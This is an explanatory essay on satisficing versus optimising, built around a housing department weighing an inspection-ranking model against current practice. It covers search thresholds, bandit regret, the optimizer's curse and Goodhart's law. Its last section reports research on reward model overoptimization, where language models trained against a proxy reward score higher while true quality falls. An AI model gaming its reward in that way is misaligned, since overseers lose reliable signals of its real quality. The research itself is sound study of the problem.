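# Satisficing, optimising, and how to test whether a new model beats current practice

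## What satisficing means and what a baseline comparison asks

Satisficing means setting a level that counts as acceptable, searching until an option reaches it, and taking that option. Optimising means choosing, from all the available options, the one that scores highest on a stated objective. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for choices in which people lack the information or computing ability to find the best option. It has recently appeared in arguments about machine learning because organisations often face this kind of choice when deciding whether to replace a practice that works passably with a model that nobody believes is perfect.

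Suppose a city housing department can inspect 300 buildings a quarter. A senior inspector picks them from complaints and memory, and about 90 turn out to have serious violations. The department's analysts have built a model that ranks every building in the city. In a trial quarter, 105 of the 300 buildings it ranked highest had serious violations, though it missed a few that tenants could easily have identified. The budget closes on 1 March, and by then the director must decide whether the model is good enough to adopt or whether to keep the inspector's list for another year.

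### Simon's argument

The director could hold out for the best possible ranking. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes what that would require. The "economic man" of textbook theory has to foresee every possible outcome of every option, value them all on one consistent scale, and know either what will happen or how probable each outcome is. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations in any complex choice. He wanted a theory for agents with the knowledge and computing ability they actually have. The subject that grew out of it is called bounded rationality, the study of choice by agents with limited information, time and computing ability.

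Simon had run into the problem twenty years earlier, in a Milwaukee field study he described in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and argued constantly about how to split the money between maintenance and play supervisors. The answer in his economics books was to shift money until the last dollar did as much good on one side as on the other. The managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of either bought, and the two departments didn't even agree on what a playground was (a green space in a grey city, or a place where children play with adult help). A housing department that has to weigh bad wiring against missing heat faces much the same difficulty.

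Such an agent can instead look for an option that is good enough. Simon's example is someone selling a house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and anything less is not. He calls this threshold the aspiration level, a term borrowed from psychology. One objection is that a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are above the threshold. Simon replies that offers on a house tend to come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the $25,000 offer may never arrive. He adds that if extra money matters much less to the seller beyond some point, classing prices only as acceptable or unacceptable is a fair approximation of the seller's preferences.

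Satisficing can take far less effort than optimising. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Looking sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player, gives about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking for a good move rather than the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

The 1955 paper has no name for the method. Simon supplied one the next year, in a paper about an organism with very little brainpower that keeps itself alive by satisficing in surroundings that suit the strategy. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since then, reduce his procedure to three steps:

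1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds that level, and take the first one that does.
3. If a fixed period passes without one, change the level by some amount and go back to step 2.

A single level often isn't enough, because people compare options on attributes that have no common unit, such as the salary, climate and prestige of two jobs. Simon's solution was to set a level for each attribute and require an option to meet all of them. Suppose the housing department wants a new way of choosing buildings that finds at least 120 serious violations per 300 inspections and takes at most 10 hours of staff time a week. Three options exist, though the department doesn't know that at the start.

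| Option | Violations found per 300 inspections | Staff hours a week | Levels of 120 and 10 | Levels of 100 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's package | 85 | 16 | Fails both | Fails both |
| Analysts' model | 105 | 6 | Fails on violations | Acceptable |
| Analysts' model with fire department records | 135 | 8 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A satisficer's choice depends on the order in which options appear and how soon it lowers its required levels. The department looks at the vendor's package first and rejects it. It then rejects the analysts' model, which finds too few violations, because each level must be met separately and the hours the model saves can't make up for the shortfall. If nothing else turns up in the time the department has allowed, it lowers the first level to 100 and takes the analysts' model. If somebody had thought of the fire department's records in the first week,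 the search would have ended there, with 30 more violations found per quarter.

Simon thought that aspiration levels change with experience, rising when acceptable options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. An agent that finds nothing acceptable can also keep its level the same and look in more places, and Simon's more persistent agents rely more on this.

### The claim that a model only has to beat current practice

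*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies the idea to decisions like the housing director's. It presents thirteen theses about applied machine learning, drawing on fifteen years of work with governments. The sixth, "Satisficing, Not Optimizing", is that a model does not need to be perfect, only better than the baseline. The baseline is whatever the organisation does now, whether that is a manual rule, a bureaucratic process, an informal bias, or nothing at all. On this view the housing department should take the model, since 105 is more than 90.

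(The "not optimizing" in the title is about accepting a model, not about building one. A learning algorithm does optimise, usually by driving a single measure of error as low as it can, and De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge this in another thesis. There is no contradiction with Simon here. He counted finding the best answer to a simplified problem as one way to satisfice on the real one.)

One of their reasons is that the optimum changes over time. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to prioritise cases, the scores affect which witnesses investigators interview and which evidence they analyse, and therefore which cases become viable. The next model then learns from records that the last one helped to produce. The best model this spring may not be the best next spring, so the director has no fixed optimum to compare a candidate model with.

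This seems right as an argument against waiting for the optimum, but it supports the baseline less than it appears to, because the baseline also changes as landlords adjust their behaviour and inspectors retire. Once the department has switched, nobody can observe what the old list would have found, as De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge. The baseline still has a practical advantage because the department can measure it now, before it decides.

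They also argue that comparing a model with an ideal doesn't help anyone decide whether to use it. Every real model falls short of the ideal, but so does the inspector, so the comparison doesn't tell the director which of the two to use next quarter. Requiring the model to be "sufficiently good" is looser and, in their view, worse, because opponents can keep raising the standard so that nothing is ever adopted. Naming the baseline prevents this. It also makes the organisation write down what it does now, which many organisations resist because the answer is embarrassing.

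Their main illustration is a system built for Johnson County, Kansas. They say it succeeded by producing a smaller and more equitable holding population than the prioritisation rule that court services already used. *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (Salomon, Bauman and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study they cite, reports a more modest result. The researchers took past records of people who had dealt with both the county's mental health centre and its jail, ranked them by risk, and found that 51% of the top 200 went to jail in the following year. For comparison, they used decision trees with only one or two questions each to imitate the rules of thumb an expert might follow. This tested predictions on old cases against a simulated baseline, so it doesn't show that the system reduced the number of people who went to jail. The county was still checking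 the lists when the paper came out. The study does show that a comparison with something like current practice is feasible and gives a clear answer.

De Unánue and Sobrino limit the thesis to decision support in institutions, such as government, public health, criminal justice and logistics, where a prediction leads to an action and the action changes the system. It does not cover predicting protein structures or classifying stars, where the prediction does not affect the thing predicted. They also admit that the thesis still needs a formal definition of the baseline and of how much improvement is enough. That is a large gap for the housing director, because a difference of 15 violations in a single quarter could well be luck, and the director cannot tell from "better" whether 91 would have been enough.

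### Where this departs from Simon

According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon later said that "best so far" summed up satisficing better than "good enough". An option that improves on current practice is in a sense the best so far, so the thesis may look like Simon's idea with a conveniently chosen aspiration level.

In Simon's account, the satisfactory level changes with what the search finds, but De Unánue and Sobrino set it at current performance. This choice matters a great deal because current performance reflects the organisation's history and may have little to do with the options available. If the inspector's memory is poor, then 90 is a low standard, and the analysts' model meets it even though one more data request would produce a version that finds 135. In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) describes a house-hunter in an unfamiliar neighbourhood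 who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes. The house-hunter may stop there, but may also conclude that the original level rested on overly pessimistic assumptions, and raise it. The baseline rule gives the housing director no prompt to reconsider the level in this way.

The Johnson County figures show how much this can matter. Salomon and colleagues report that their model did nearly 500% better than picking people at random and 25% better than simple heuristics, so the heuristics must have done roughly four or five times as well as random picking. A county that had been choosing people roughly at random could have adopted a two-question rule, easily beaten its current practice, and never learned that a better option existed.

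It helps to set "better than now" beside other meanings of "good enough". Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, writing about ethics, distinguishes two. An outcome can be good enough because it lies above some absolute level, or because it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Suppose the housing department thinks a decent service would find at least 150 violations, which none of its options can do. On the absolute reading, falling short of the level is no excuse for slacking: the department must do the best it can, and that means 135. Suppose instead that it wants two thirds of the improvement within reach. The most it can gain is 45 violations, two thirds of that is 30, and the bar sits at 120. The analysts' model, at 105, fails on either reading and passes only against the baseline. (The order can flip. If 80 violations were plenty, a much cheaper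 model that found 85 would be good enough in the absolute sense and would still lose to the inspector.)

Satisficing as a rule for ending a search is easily confused with satisficing as a standard for accepting an option. Schmidtz defends only the first. People have other things to do, so it can make sense to stop looking for a house once a satisfactory one appears. He does not think that being satisfactory is a reason to prefer an option to a better one already on the table. If a seller gets two satisfactory offers on the same day, $200,000 and $210,000, and would rather have the larger sum, the seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because the other offer is too. Another philosopher, Michael Slote, disagrees and thinks a person of modest wants may rationally take the lesser option without any special reason. That is hard to accept even for a private seller,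 and harder for a public body that has to explain its decisions to tenants.

In a baseline comparison, the satisficing is in the decision not to look for a third option. If the only options are the inspector's list and the analysts' model, an optimiser trying to find the most violations would also choose the model. If the director already knows that adding the fire department's records would raise the count from 105 to 135, beating the inspector is no reason to adopt the version that finds 105, although the extra staff hours or a privacy problem might be. If the director only suspects that a better option exists, the comparison with the inspector isn't enough to decide whether to look for it before 1 March.

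## Deciding whether to look for the best option or stop at a good one

Beating the inspector shows that the analysts' model is an improvement. Whether the housing director should ask for another version before adopting it depends on what another attempt would cost and how much better the result is likely to be. If the director knows both, they can calculate an exact aspiration level, which is the level of performance at which to stop looking and adopt the model.

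### Searching when the range of options is known

Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of economics lecture slides, derives the level for a buyer in a car lot. The buyer learns what a car is worth only by inspecting it, each inspection costs c, and the buyer can always go back to a car seen earlier. Suppose the best car so far is worth x. If the next car is worth more, say u, the buyer gains u − x. If it is worth less, the buyer keeps the old one and gains nothing. Averaged over all the values the next car might have, the expected gain from one more look is

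∫ (u − x) f(u) du, taken over all values of u above x,

where f is the probability distribution of car values. The buyer should look again as long as this exceeds c. The gain shrinks as x rises, so there is a single value, x*, at which it equals the cost. Below x* the buyer keeps looking, and above it the buyer stops.

The rule is right even though it accounts for only one more look and the buyer could take several. Dean checks this by working backwards from the end of the lot. With one car left, the rule is plainly right. With two left and nothing yet above x*, another look is worth taking, because the buyer could always look once and then stop. With two left and a car above x* in hand, the buyer will stop after the next car, whatever it is like, so only that one look matters, and it isn't worth taking. The same argument then covers three cars, four, and so on, so x* stays the same throughout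 the search.

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − x)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives x* = 1 − √(2c). A fraction 1 − x* of options reach this level, so the search takes 1/(1 − x*) looks on average, provided the options don't run out.

| Cost of one look (c) | Level (x*) | Looks on average | Average value taken | Value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
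| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If each car costs 0.02 to see, a buyer who looked at 20 would end up with a better one, worth about 0.95 on average, but would have spent 0.40 on looking. Six is the best number to fix in advance, and it leaves only 0.74 after costs, compared with 0.80 for the threshold. A buyer who fixes the number has to keep looking even after finding a very good car early, and has to stop at the last one even if every car so far has been poor.

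Dean also finds that the level falls as looking takes more time, effort or money. It rises one for one with the average quality of the options, and it rises when their quality varies more, because a wide spread makes a very good option more likely. The number of options makes no difference, so a lot with 1,000 cars doesn't justify a higher level than a lot with 50.

Suppose the housing director thinks that a new version of the ranking is equally likely to find any number of violations from 60 to 160 a quarter, and that building and testing one uses staff time worth 8 violations. If the department will use the ranking for a single quarter, c is 8/100, or 0.08 of the range, and the level is 120. If it will use the ranking for a year, the 8 violations are spread over four quarters, so c drops to 0.02 and the level rises to 140. The version that finds 135 is good enough for a quarter but not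 for a year. The inspector's 90 is the department's fallback if the search fails. It doesn't affect either level, and it would end the search only if it were above the level.

All this assumes that earlier options remain available, which isn't the case in the secretary problem. An employer interviews candidates in random order, can only rank each one against those already seen, must accept or reject each on the spot, and counts anything but the best candidate as failure. According to Artinger and colleagues, the statisticians John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller showed in 1966 that the employer should reject the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them.

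To derive the figure, suppose the employer lets a fraction x of the candidates go by and the best candidate arrives at a later point t. The employer is still looking at t only if the best of everyone before t was among those let go, which has probability x/t. Integrating over t from x to 1 gives a chance of success of x·ln(1/x). This is highest at x = 1/e, about 0.37, where the chance of success is also 1/e, so the best possible policy fails nearly two times in three. It is also a threshold rule, with the threshold set by the best candidate in the opening sample.

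The 37% figure depends heavily on the all-or-nothing goal. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller found in 1999 that an employer who wants high average quality should start choosing sooner. A public body comparing models is usually in a position closer to the car buyer's, since its current practice and the analysts' model will both still be available next month. The secretary problem fits better when a vendor's offer will soon expire.

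### Whether people search this way

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested the threshold model in an experiment published in 2011. Subjects chose among written-out sums such as "four plus eight minus four", each worth its total in dollars. The experimenters knew which option was best, but subjects had to do tedious arithmetic to find it. They had no time limit. With 10 options and three operations in each sum, subjects missed the best option 7% of the time. With 40 options and seven operations, they missed it 65% of the time and earned an average of $7.12 less than it was worth.

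You can't tell how somebody searched from their final choice alone, so the researchers ran a second version with 76 people and 978 rounds. Subjects could change their selection whenever they liked, and the selection that counted was the one they held at a random moment in the two minutes, so their best strategy was to keep the best sum found so far selected. According to Dean's slides, between 82% and 97% of the data in each condition fitted a search in which people switch only to something better. Subjects also tended to stop once they had found a sum above some level.

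People who miss the best option may have looked at every option and made addition errors, rather than stopped at a good one. Dean's *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1* reports that simulated subjects who searched this way missed the best option 44% of the time in the hardest condition, while real subjects missed it 81% of the time.

As the theory predicts, the estimated level was lower for harder sums, which take more effort to inspect. With 10 options, it fell from about 9.5 to 6.4. But the level also rose with the number of options, from 9.5 to 15.5 for the easier sums, when according to the formula it should not change. People seem to stop at a threshold, but not the one an optimiser would set.

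### Searching when the range of options is unknown

The housing director has no real basis for the range of 60 to 160, and the first few attempts would be evidence about it. The director should keep the level if three poor versions in a row are just bad luck, but lower it if they mean that the city's records contain little information about wiring. Dean warns that a constant level is optimal only if the searcher isn't learning about the distribution during the search. Simon had the same reservation about a formula he derived for his house seller. To use it, the seller would need virtually complete knowledge of the offers in every later period.

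Artinger and colleagues build their survey on the difference between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the chooser knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, the chooser can't list some of the outcomes in advance, as when planning a picnic, an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. They put problems such as chess in a separate class, because the rules are known but no computer can work through all the possibilities.

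They conclude that satisficing is usually inferior under risk. A chooser who can compare every option at no cost can find the best one, which a satisficer may miss. But when search is costly, stopping at the first option that meets a threshold can be optimal, as it is for the car buyer. Under uncertainty, they find that no class of strategy is best in general, and that simple rules built on aspiration levels often match or beat complex ones.

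They explain this by dividing a prediction's error into three parts: bias, which is how far the method is off on average; variance, which is how much its predictions change with the data it learned from; and noise, which no method can remove. A model with many adjustable weights can have little bias, but its estimates of those weights vary widely when the sample is small. The predictions of a rule with one weight or none barely change from sample to sample. Under risk there is nothing to estimate, so variance disappears and only the simple rule's bias is left.

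Marketing managers often assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for a set number of days won't buy again. In tests on data from three industries, this rule predicted later purchases at least as well as a purpose-built statistical model. In investing, the textbook method of calculating how much to put into each of 25 assets would need about 250 years of stock data to do better than splitting the money equally.

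These results apply less directly to the director's problem than they may seem to. According to the survey, the equal split isn't a satisficing rule, since it involves neither search nor an aspiration level. Many of the other examples use a threshold to make a prediction, not to end a search at the first acceptable option. The advantage also depends on scarce data. In one comparison across 63 datasets, it vanished as the samples grew. Artinger and colleagues also advise choosing among rules by testing them against each other on unseen data and keeping whichever does best, which is optimising over a short list. For the housing department, the lesson is to test a two-question rule alongside the analysts' model.

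Used-car dealers come closer to Simon's case, because they sell to buyers whose limits they don't know. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed two BMW models on Germany's largest used-car website for 15 months from December 2010. They tracked 16,356 cars at 628 dealers from first posting to last, and separately interviewed 55 dealers. Cuts made up 97% of all price changes. The average dealer started slightly below the middle of the range others were asking for matching cars, waited about a month, and then cut the price by about 3%. This is Simon's procedure, with the asking price as the aspiration level.

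An odd side effect is that a dealer with two near-identical cars will often ask less for the one that has been for sale longer, and 14% of the cars had a near-identical car at the same dealer.

The headline figure of 97% of dealers pricing by aspiration level includes the 19% who set one price and never changed it, though they offered only 3% of the cars. About 78% of dealers visibly lowered their level over time. Dealers waited about 3% less time before cutting a price for each extra competitor nearby, possibly because dealers in a busier market learn sooner that a price is too high. But the number of dealers, population density and local income together explained only about 3% of the variation in waiting times, so most of the variation has some other cause.

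Artinger and Gigerenzer report first evidence that the method can earn more than randomising prices, the strategy that economic theory predicts for such a market. A dealer with good data and better software might still earn more. The study is good evidence of what experienced people do when they can't calculate the optimum, but weaker evidence that they are right to do it.

### Learning from repeated choices

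In the car lot, one look reveals what an option is worth, but a method that finds 105 violations in one quarter's inspections might average 95 a quarter over the years. When every trial gives a noisy reading and every trial of a poor option is itself a loss, the chooser faces what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. The housing department would face one if it divided its inspections among the inspector's list, the model and the model with fire records, then shifted inspections towards whichever seemed to work.

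The usual measure of performance is regret, the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that an optimiser's regret must keep growing, at least with the logarithm of the number of trials, because the optimiser can never stop checking the alternatives. Closer options need more checks, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the gap between them. If a method finds violations in 45% of buildings, distinguishing it from one that finds them in 44% takes about 225 times as many inspections as distinguishing it from one that finds them in 30%.

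A satisficer can leave close comparisons unresolved. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, measure regret against a threshold. Choosing an option below the threshold adds its shortfall to the regret, and choosing one above it adds nothing. If the department's target is 40%, the methods at 44% and 45% both meet it, and the department need not find out which is better. If at least one option beats the target and conditions are stable, the total shortfall stays below a fixed amount however long the choosing goes on, as Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) summarise in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*.

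Over a short horizon, a department can lose more by looking for a better method than it gains. If it spends a quarter trying a method that finds 60 violations instead of the usual 105, it finds 45 fewer. If the experimenting eventually turns up a method that finds 110, the department gains five violations a quarter and needs nine quarters to make up the loss. A department that expects to change its whole approach in two years shouldn't start experimenting, because it would have at most eight quarters to benefit.

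*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) analyses a simple rule of this kind. The rule scores each option by subtracting the target from its average payoff so far and multiplying the difference by the number of times it has been tried, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. If the target is 0.7, both fall short, with scores of −2.1 and −0.2, and the rule picks the less familiar option, which might still turn out well. If the target is 0.3, both pass, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and the rule picks the more familiar one.

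Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that, if any option beats the target, the rule eventually settles on one that does. They also show that ordinary regret, measured against the best option, stays finite if the target lies between the best option and the second best. Their argument for the second result relies on approximations, which they support with simulations. But to put the target there, a chooser has to know roughly how good the best option is.

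The same rule performs badly if no option can reach the target. Each option's score falls whenever the department tries it, so the rule keeps switching between options. Suppose the department's target is to find violations in 50% of inspected buildings, and its three methods achieve 30%, 35% and 45%. In the long run, the rule gives each method a share of inspections in inverse proportion to how far it falls short of the target. The best method gets about 63% of inspections, and the two worse methods share the other 37% indefinitely. The department finds about 122 violations a quarter, compared with the 135 it could find by using only the best method.

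In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) simulated a choice among eight options with a target of 100% success. Exploration never settled, and regret grew linearly. They then lowered the target towards the best average observed so far as evidence against the other options built up. This reduced regret, although they have no proof that it always will. The method is Simon's third step, lowering the target when no option reaches it, with a formula for how far to lower it.

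Another remedy is to build in a return to optimising. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) deals with choices that use up a limited resource, such as a budget. Its algorithm keeps the total shortfall below a constant when the target is attainable, and otherwise does about as well by the ordinary measure as the optimising method it contains. The constant depends on how far the best option exceeds the target, so a target set just below the best achievable result loses much of the benefit. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026), on radio antennas, has a similar safeguard. When the target is unattainable, regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of trials.

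When conditions change, an option that was acceptable last year may no longer be. Zhang and colleagues prove that if conditions change even once, at an unknown time, the total shortfall no longer has a fixed limit. With L stable periods and T trials, the shortfall has to grow in proportion to L log T. If the chooser knew when the changes would come, it could start afresh each time, and each change would add only a fixed amount to the shortfall. The extra growth therefore comes from having to detect the changes. This growth is slow (going from a thousand trials to a million only doubles the logarithm), so it is no reason to give up on targets. But a department does need to keep checking the method it has chosen.

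### The objection that satisficing is only optimisation with search costs counted

The car buyer's threshold was the result of a maximisation. An economist might say that satisficing is always maximisation of this kind, because people who stop early are maximising value minus the time and money spent looking, and that Simon renamed an old idea.

The economist is right when the chooser knows the costs and the distribution. Some evidence also supports the wider claim. Artinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people balance mental effort against accuracy quite sensibly and switch to simpler strategies under time pressure.

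But a chooser who doesn't know the distribution can't carry out the maximisation. Estimating it takes time and effort, so the chooser has to decide how much estimating is worthwhile, which is another problem of the same kind. The economist John Conlisk pointed out in 1996 that this regress has no end. In practice somebody ends it by judgement, for example by deciding that two weeks of analysis is enough. The person deciding can't tell whether two weeks is optimal, although an observer who knew everything could tell afterwards.

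The statistical results are also hard to reconcile with the economist's account. Most of the comparisons in which simple rules did well scored them on accuracy alone, ignoring the effort of search and computing. Saved effort therefore can't explain why a simple rule predicted better in those comparisons.

A workable compromise is to calculate one step ahead. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues gave people a choice among eight options with nine attributes each, a problem too large to solve exactly. According to Artinger and colleagues, people behaved as if they compared stopping now with stopping after one more piece of information, and ignored everything beyond that. In the car lot, this method is exactly optimal. The housing director can use it with rough numbers. If the best version so far finds 135 violations a quarter and the range is 60 to 160, one more attempt will add about 3 violations a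 quarter on average. An attempt must add more than 8 violations in total to be worthwhile, so the director has reason to try again if the department will use the ranking for a year, which would add about 12, but not if it will use the ranking only once.

### The objection that satisficing permits refusing a free improvement

The other objection comes from ethics, where some philosophers have proposed that an act is right if its results are good enough. Ben Bradley argued in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that every version of this view permits people to prevent good things for no reason. Suppose the housing department's target is 100 violations a quarter, and its ranking, which uses fire records, finds 135. If somebody disconnected the fire records, the ranking would find 105. That still meets the target, so the satisficing standard permits it, even though it helps nobody and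 leaves 30 dangerous buildings uninspected each quarter.

One reply is to allow less than the best only when doing better would demand too much of the person acting. Bradley considered versions based on personal sacrifice and found that they fail too. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) instead limits how much effort of will morality can require of someone. This view does not excuse disconnecting the fire records, because leaving them connected takes no effort.

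A rule for when to stop searching can avoid the problem more simply. Dean's car buyer stops looking at more cars but still chooses the best one seen so far. Schmidtz defends this use of satisficing, and Bradley's objection doesn't apply to it.

The objection does apply to some of the bandit rules. With a target of 0.3, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule stays with the option averaging 0.4 although the other has averaged 0.6. This caution is defensible when the other option has been tried only twice. But if the familiar option keeps averaging 0.4, its score keeps rising and the rule never tries the other one again. Regret measured against the target doesn't include this loss, because anything above the target counts as zero regret. An organisation that reports only whether it met its target can miss the same kind of loss, and it can fix this by recording the best result it has seen anywhere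 alongside the target.

### When to optimise and when to stop

Optimising is the better policy when the options are already available and easy to compare. The director who has three finished rankings and a set of old inspection records should score all three and choose the best, taking into account staff time and other costs, and allowing for the highest of several noisy scores being partly luck. Optimising is also more worthwhile when the choice will be in use for a long time, because the benefits of a small improvement add up, and when there is plenty of data about a situation that isn't changing much. When the options differ widely, it is worth searching longer even if each one takes a lot of time or money to examine.

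Stopping at a good option makes sense when the likely improvement doesn't justify the time or money another attempt would take, or when the remaining options are too similar to tell apart with the trials the organisation can run. It also makes sense when the choice will be out of date before its benefits could outweigh the effort of a long search. Not knowing the range of options is a weaker reason to stop. The organisation can't then calculate exactly how good an option must be before it stops looking, but a brief look at an unfamiliar option is often the quickest way to learn the range.

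Whoever sets a level should also decide in advance what to do if no option reaches it, either lowering the level on a set date or returning to the best option found so far. The fire department's records are worth requesting before 1 March, because checking them would take the housing director little effort and could bring a large gain. Commissioning an entirely new model by then is probably not worthwhile. If the records don't arrive in time, the director can still choose between the inspector's list and the model that finds 105.

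## Choosing metrics: one score to maximise, or minimum levels on several

So far the housing director has used a single number to compare ways of choosing buildings, the count of serious violations found in 300 inspections. Dividing that count by 300 gives precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked cases that are true cases, where k is the number of cases the organisation can act on. The inspector's list has a precision of 30%. De Unánue and Sobrino prefer this kind of metric to overall accuracy, because a department that can inspect only 300 buildings gains nothing from a good ranking of the rest.

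But precision doesn't show whether landlords repair what the inspectors find, or whether inspections reach tenants who never complain. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that institutional problems almost always have several objectives, since resources are limited and people want different things from the same system. A department that maximises precision alone can end up worse off because its model scored well by luck in testing, the score stops matching the goal, or staff neglect work that nobody counts.

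### Luck in testing

Suppose ten candidate models each have a true score of 80%, and the test of each has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2 percentage points. If the organisation picks the model with the highest test score, that score will be about 83% on average. Each test is right on average, so the extra 3 points come entirely from picking the highest result. If current practice has a true score of 81%, the organisation will probably replace it with a slightly worse model and expect an improvement.

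The inflation equals the standard error multiplied by the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows with n, the number of candidates, but more and more slowly.

| Equally good candidates | Largest error, in standard errors | Winner's apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero but the best-looking one appears to be worth 0.85 standard deviations. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the simulated figures behind that finding because of an error in the model, but the pattern held.

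For the housing department, a count of 105 violations in 300 inspections has a standard error of about 8. If the analysts built ten versions that all average 105, and tested each on its own 300 buildings, the highest-scoring version would appear to find about 118. Its lead over the inspector's 90 would appear to be 28 instead of 15. Testing every version on the same buildings reduces this inflation, because a lucky sample then raises all the scores together. If the versions share three quarters of the variance in their errors, the inflation is half as large.

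The highest scorer may still be the right choice. If the tests are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, no other pick is better on average, and the mistake is only to believe the score. When some tests are noisier than others, the highest scorer can be the wrong choice too. The usual correction pulls each score towards the average for all candidates, and pulls harder when the test is noisier:

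best estimate = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the candidates' true scores and E is the variance of the test's error. Suppose true scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate that scored 84 in a test with a standard error of 1 has a best estimate of 83.2. Another that scored 86 in a small test with a standard error of 4 comes down to 81.2, so the department should prefer the first. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian corrections of this type, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper published a year after theirs that used the same approach. An organisation that doesn't want to estimate V can test the winner again on new cases and ignore its first score.

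### A score that stops matching the goal

With errors like these, a higher score still indicates a better candidate on average. Goodhart's law describes a worse problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now usually quote the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure here is a proxy metric, which stands in for the outcome people care about.

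*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of an AI system. Each output has a proxy score, weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

| Output | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If C is rare, anyone who checks the proxy on ordinary cases will conclude that it works, because A beats B on both the proxy and the real goal. But searching for the highest proxy score will lead them to choose C, which is the worst of the three on the real goal.

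Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking the results with people would have taken too many ratings, so the OpenAI researchers instead used a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on up to 90% of those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored its answers with the gold model.

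They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers the proxy scores highly. Either way, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score, R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
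- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The gain disappears at twice that distance, and beyond it the answers are worse than the original model's. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the data was in.

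Luck in testing can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true value still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly, as in the correction formula from the previous section. The true value can fall only if errors are larger or more common among the highest scorers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes these errors to strong optimisation, which produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data and that the evaluator scores mainly on superficial features.

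Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere but has also shown that it isn't universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A flawed proxy may even do no harm. A score that is always too high by the same amount, for example, still ranks everything correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

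Where a score's errors fall matters most. Suppose the scores of some options are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each score equals the option's true value, except that the top-scoring 5% are worthless, perhaps because of duplicated records. If someone draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest score, its average true value is n/(n + 1) × 0.95<sup>n+1</sup>.

| Options drawn (n) | Average true value of the one kept |
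|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
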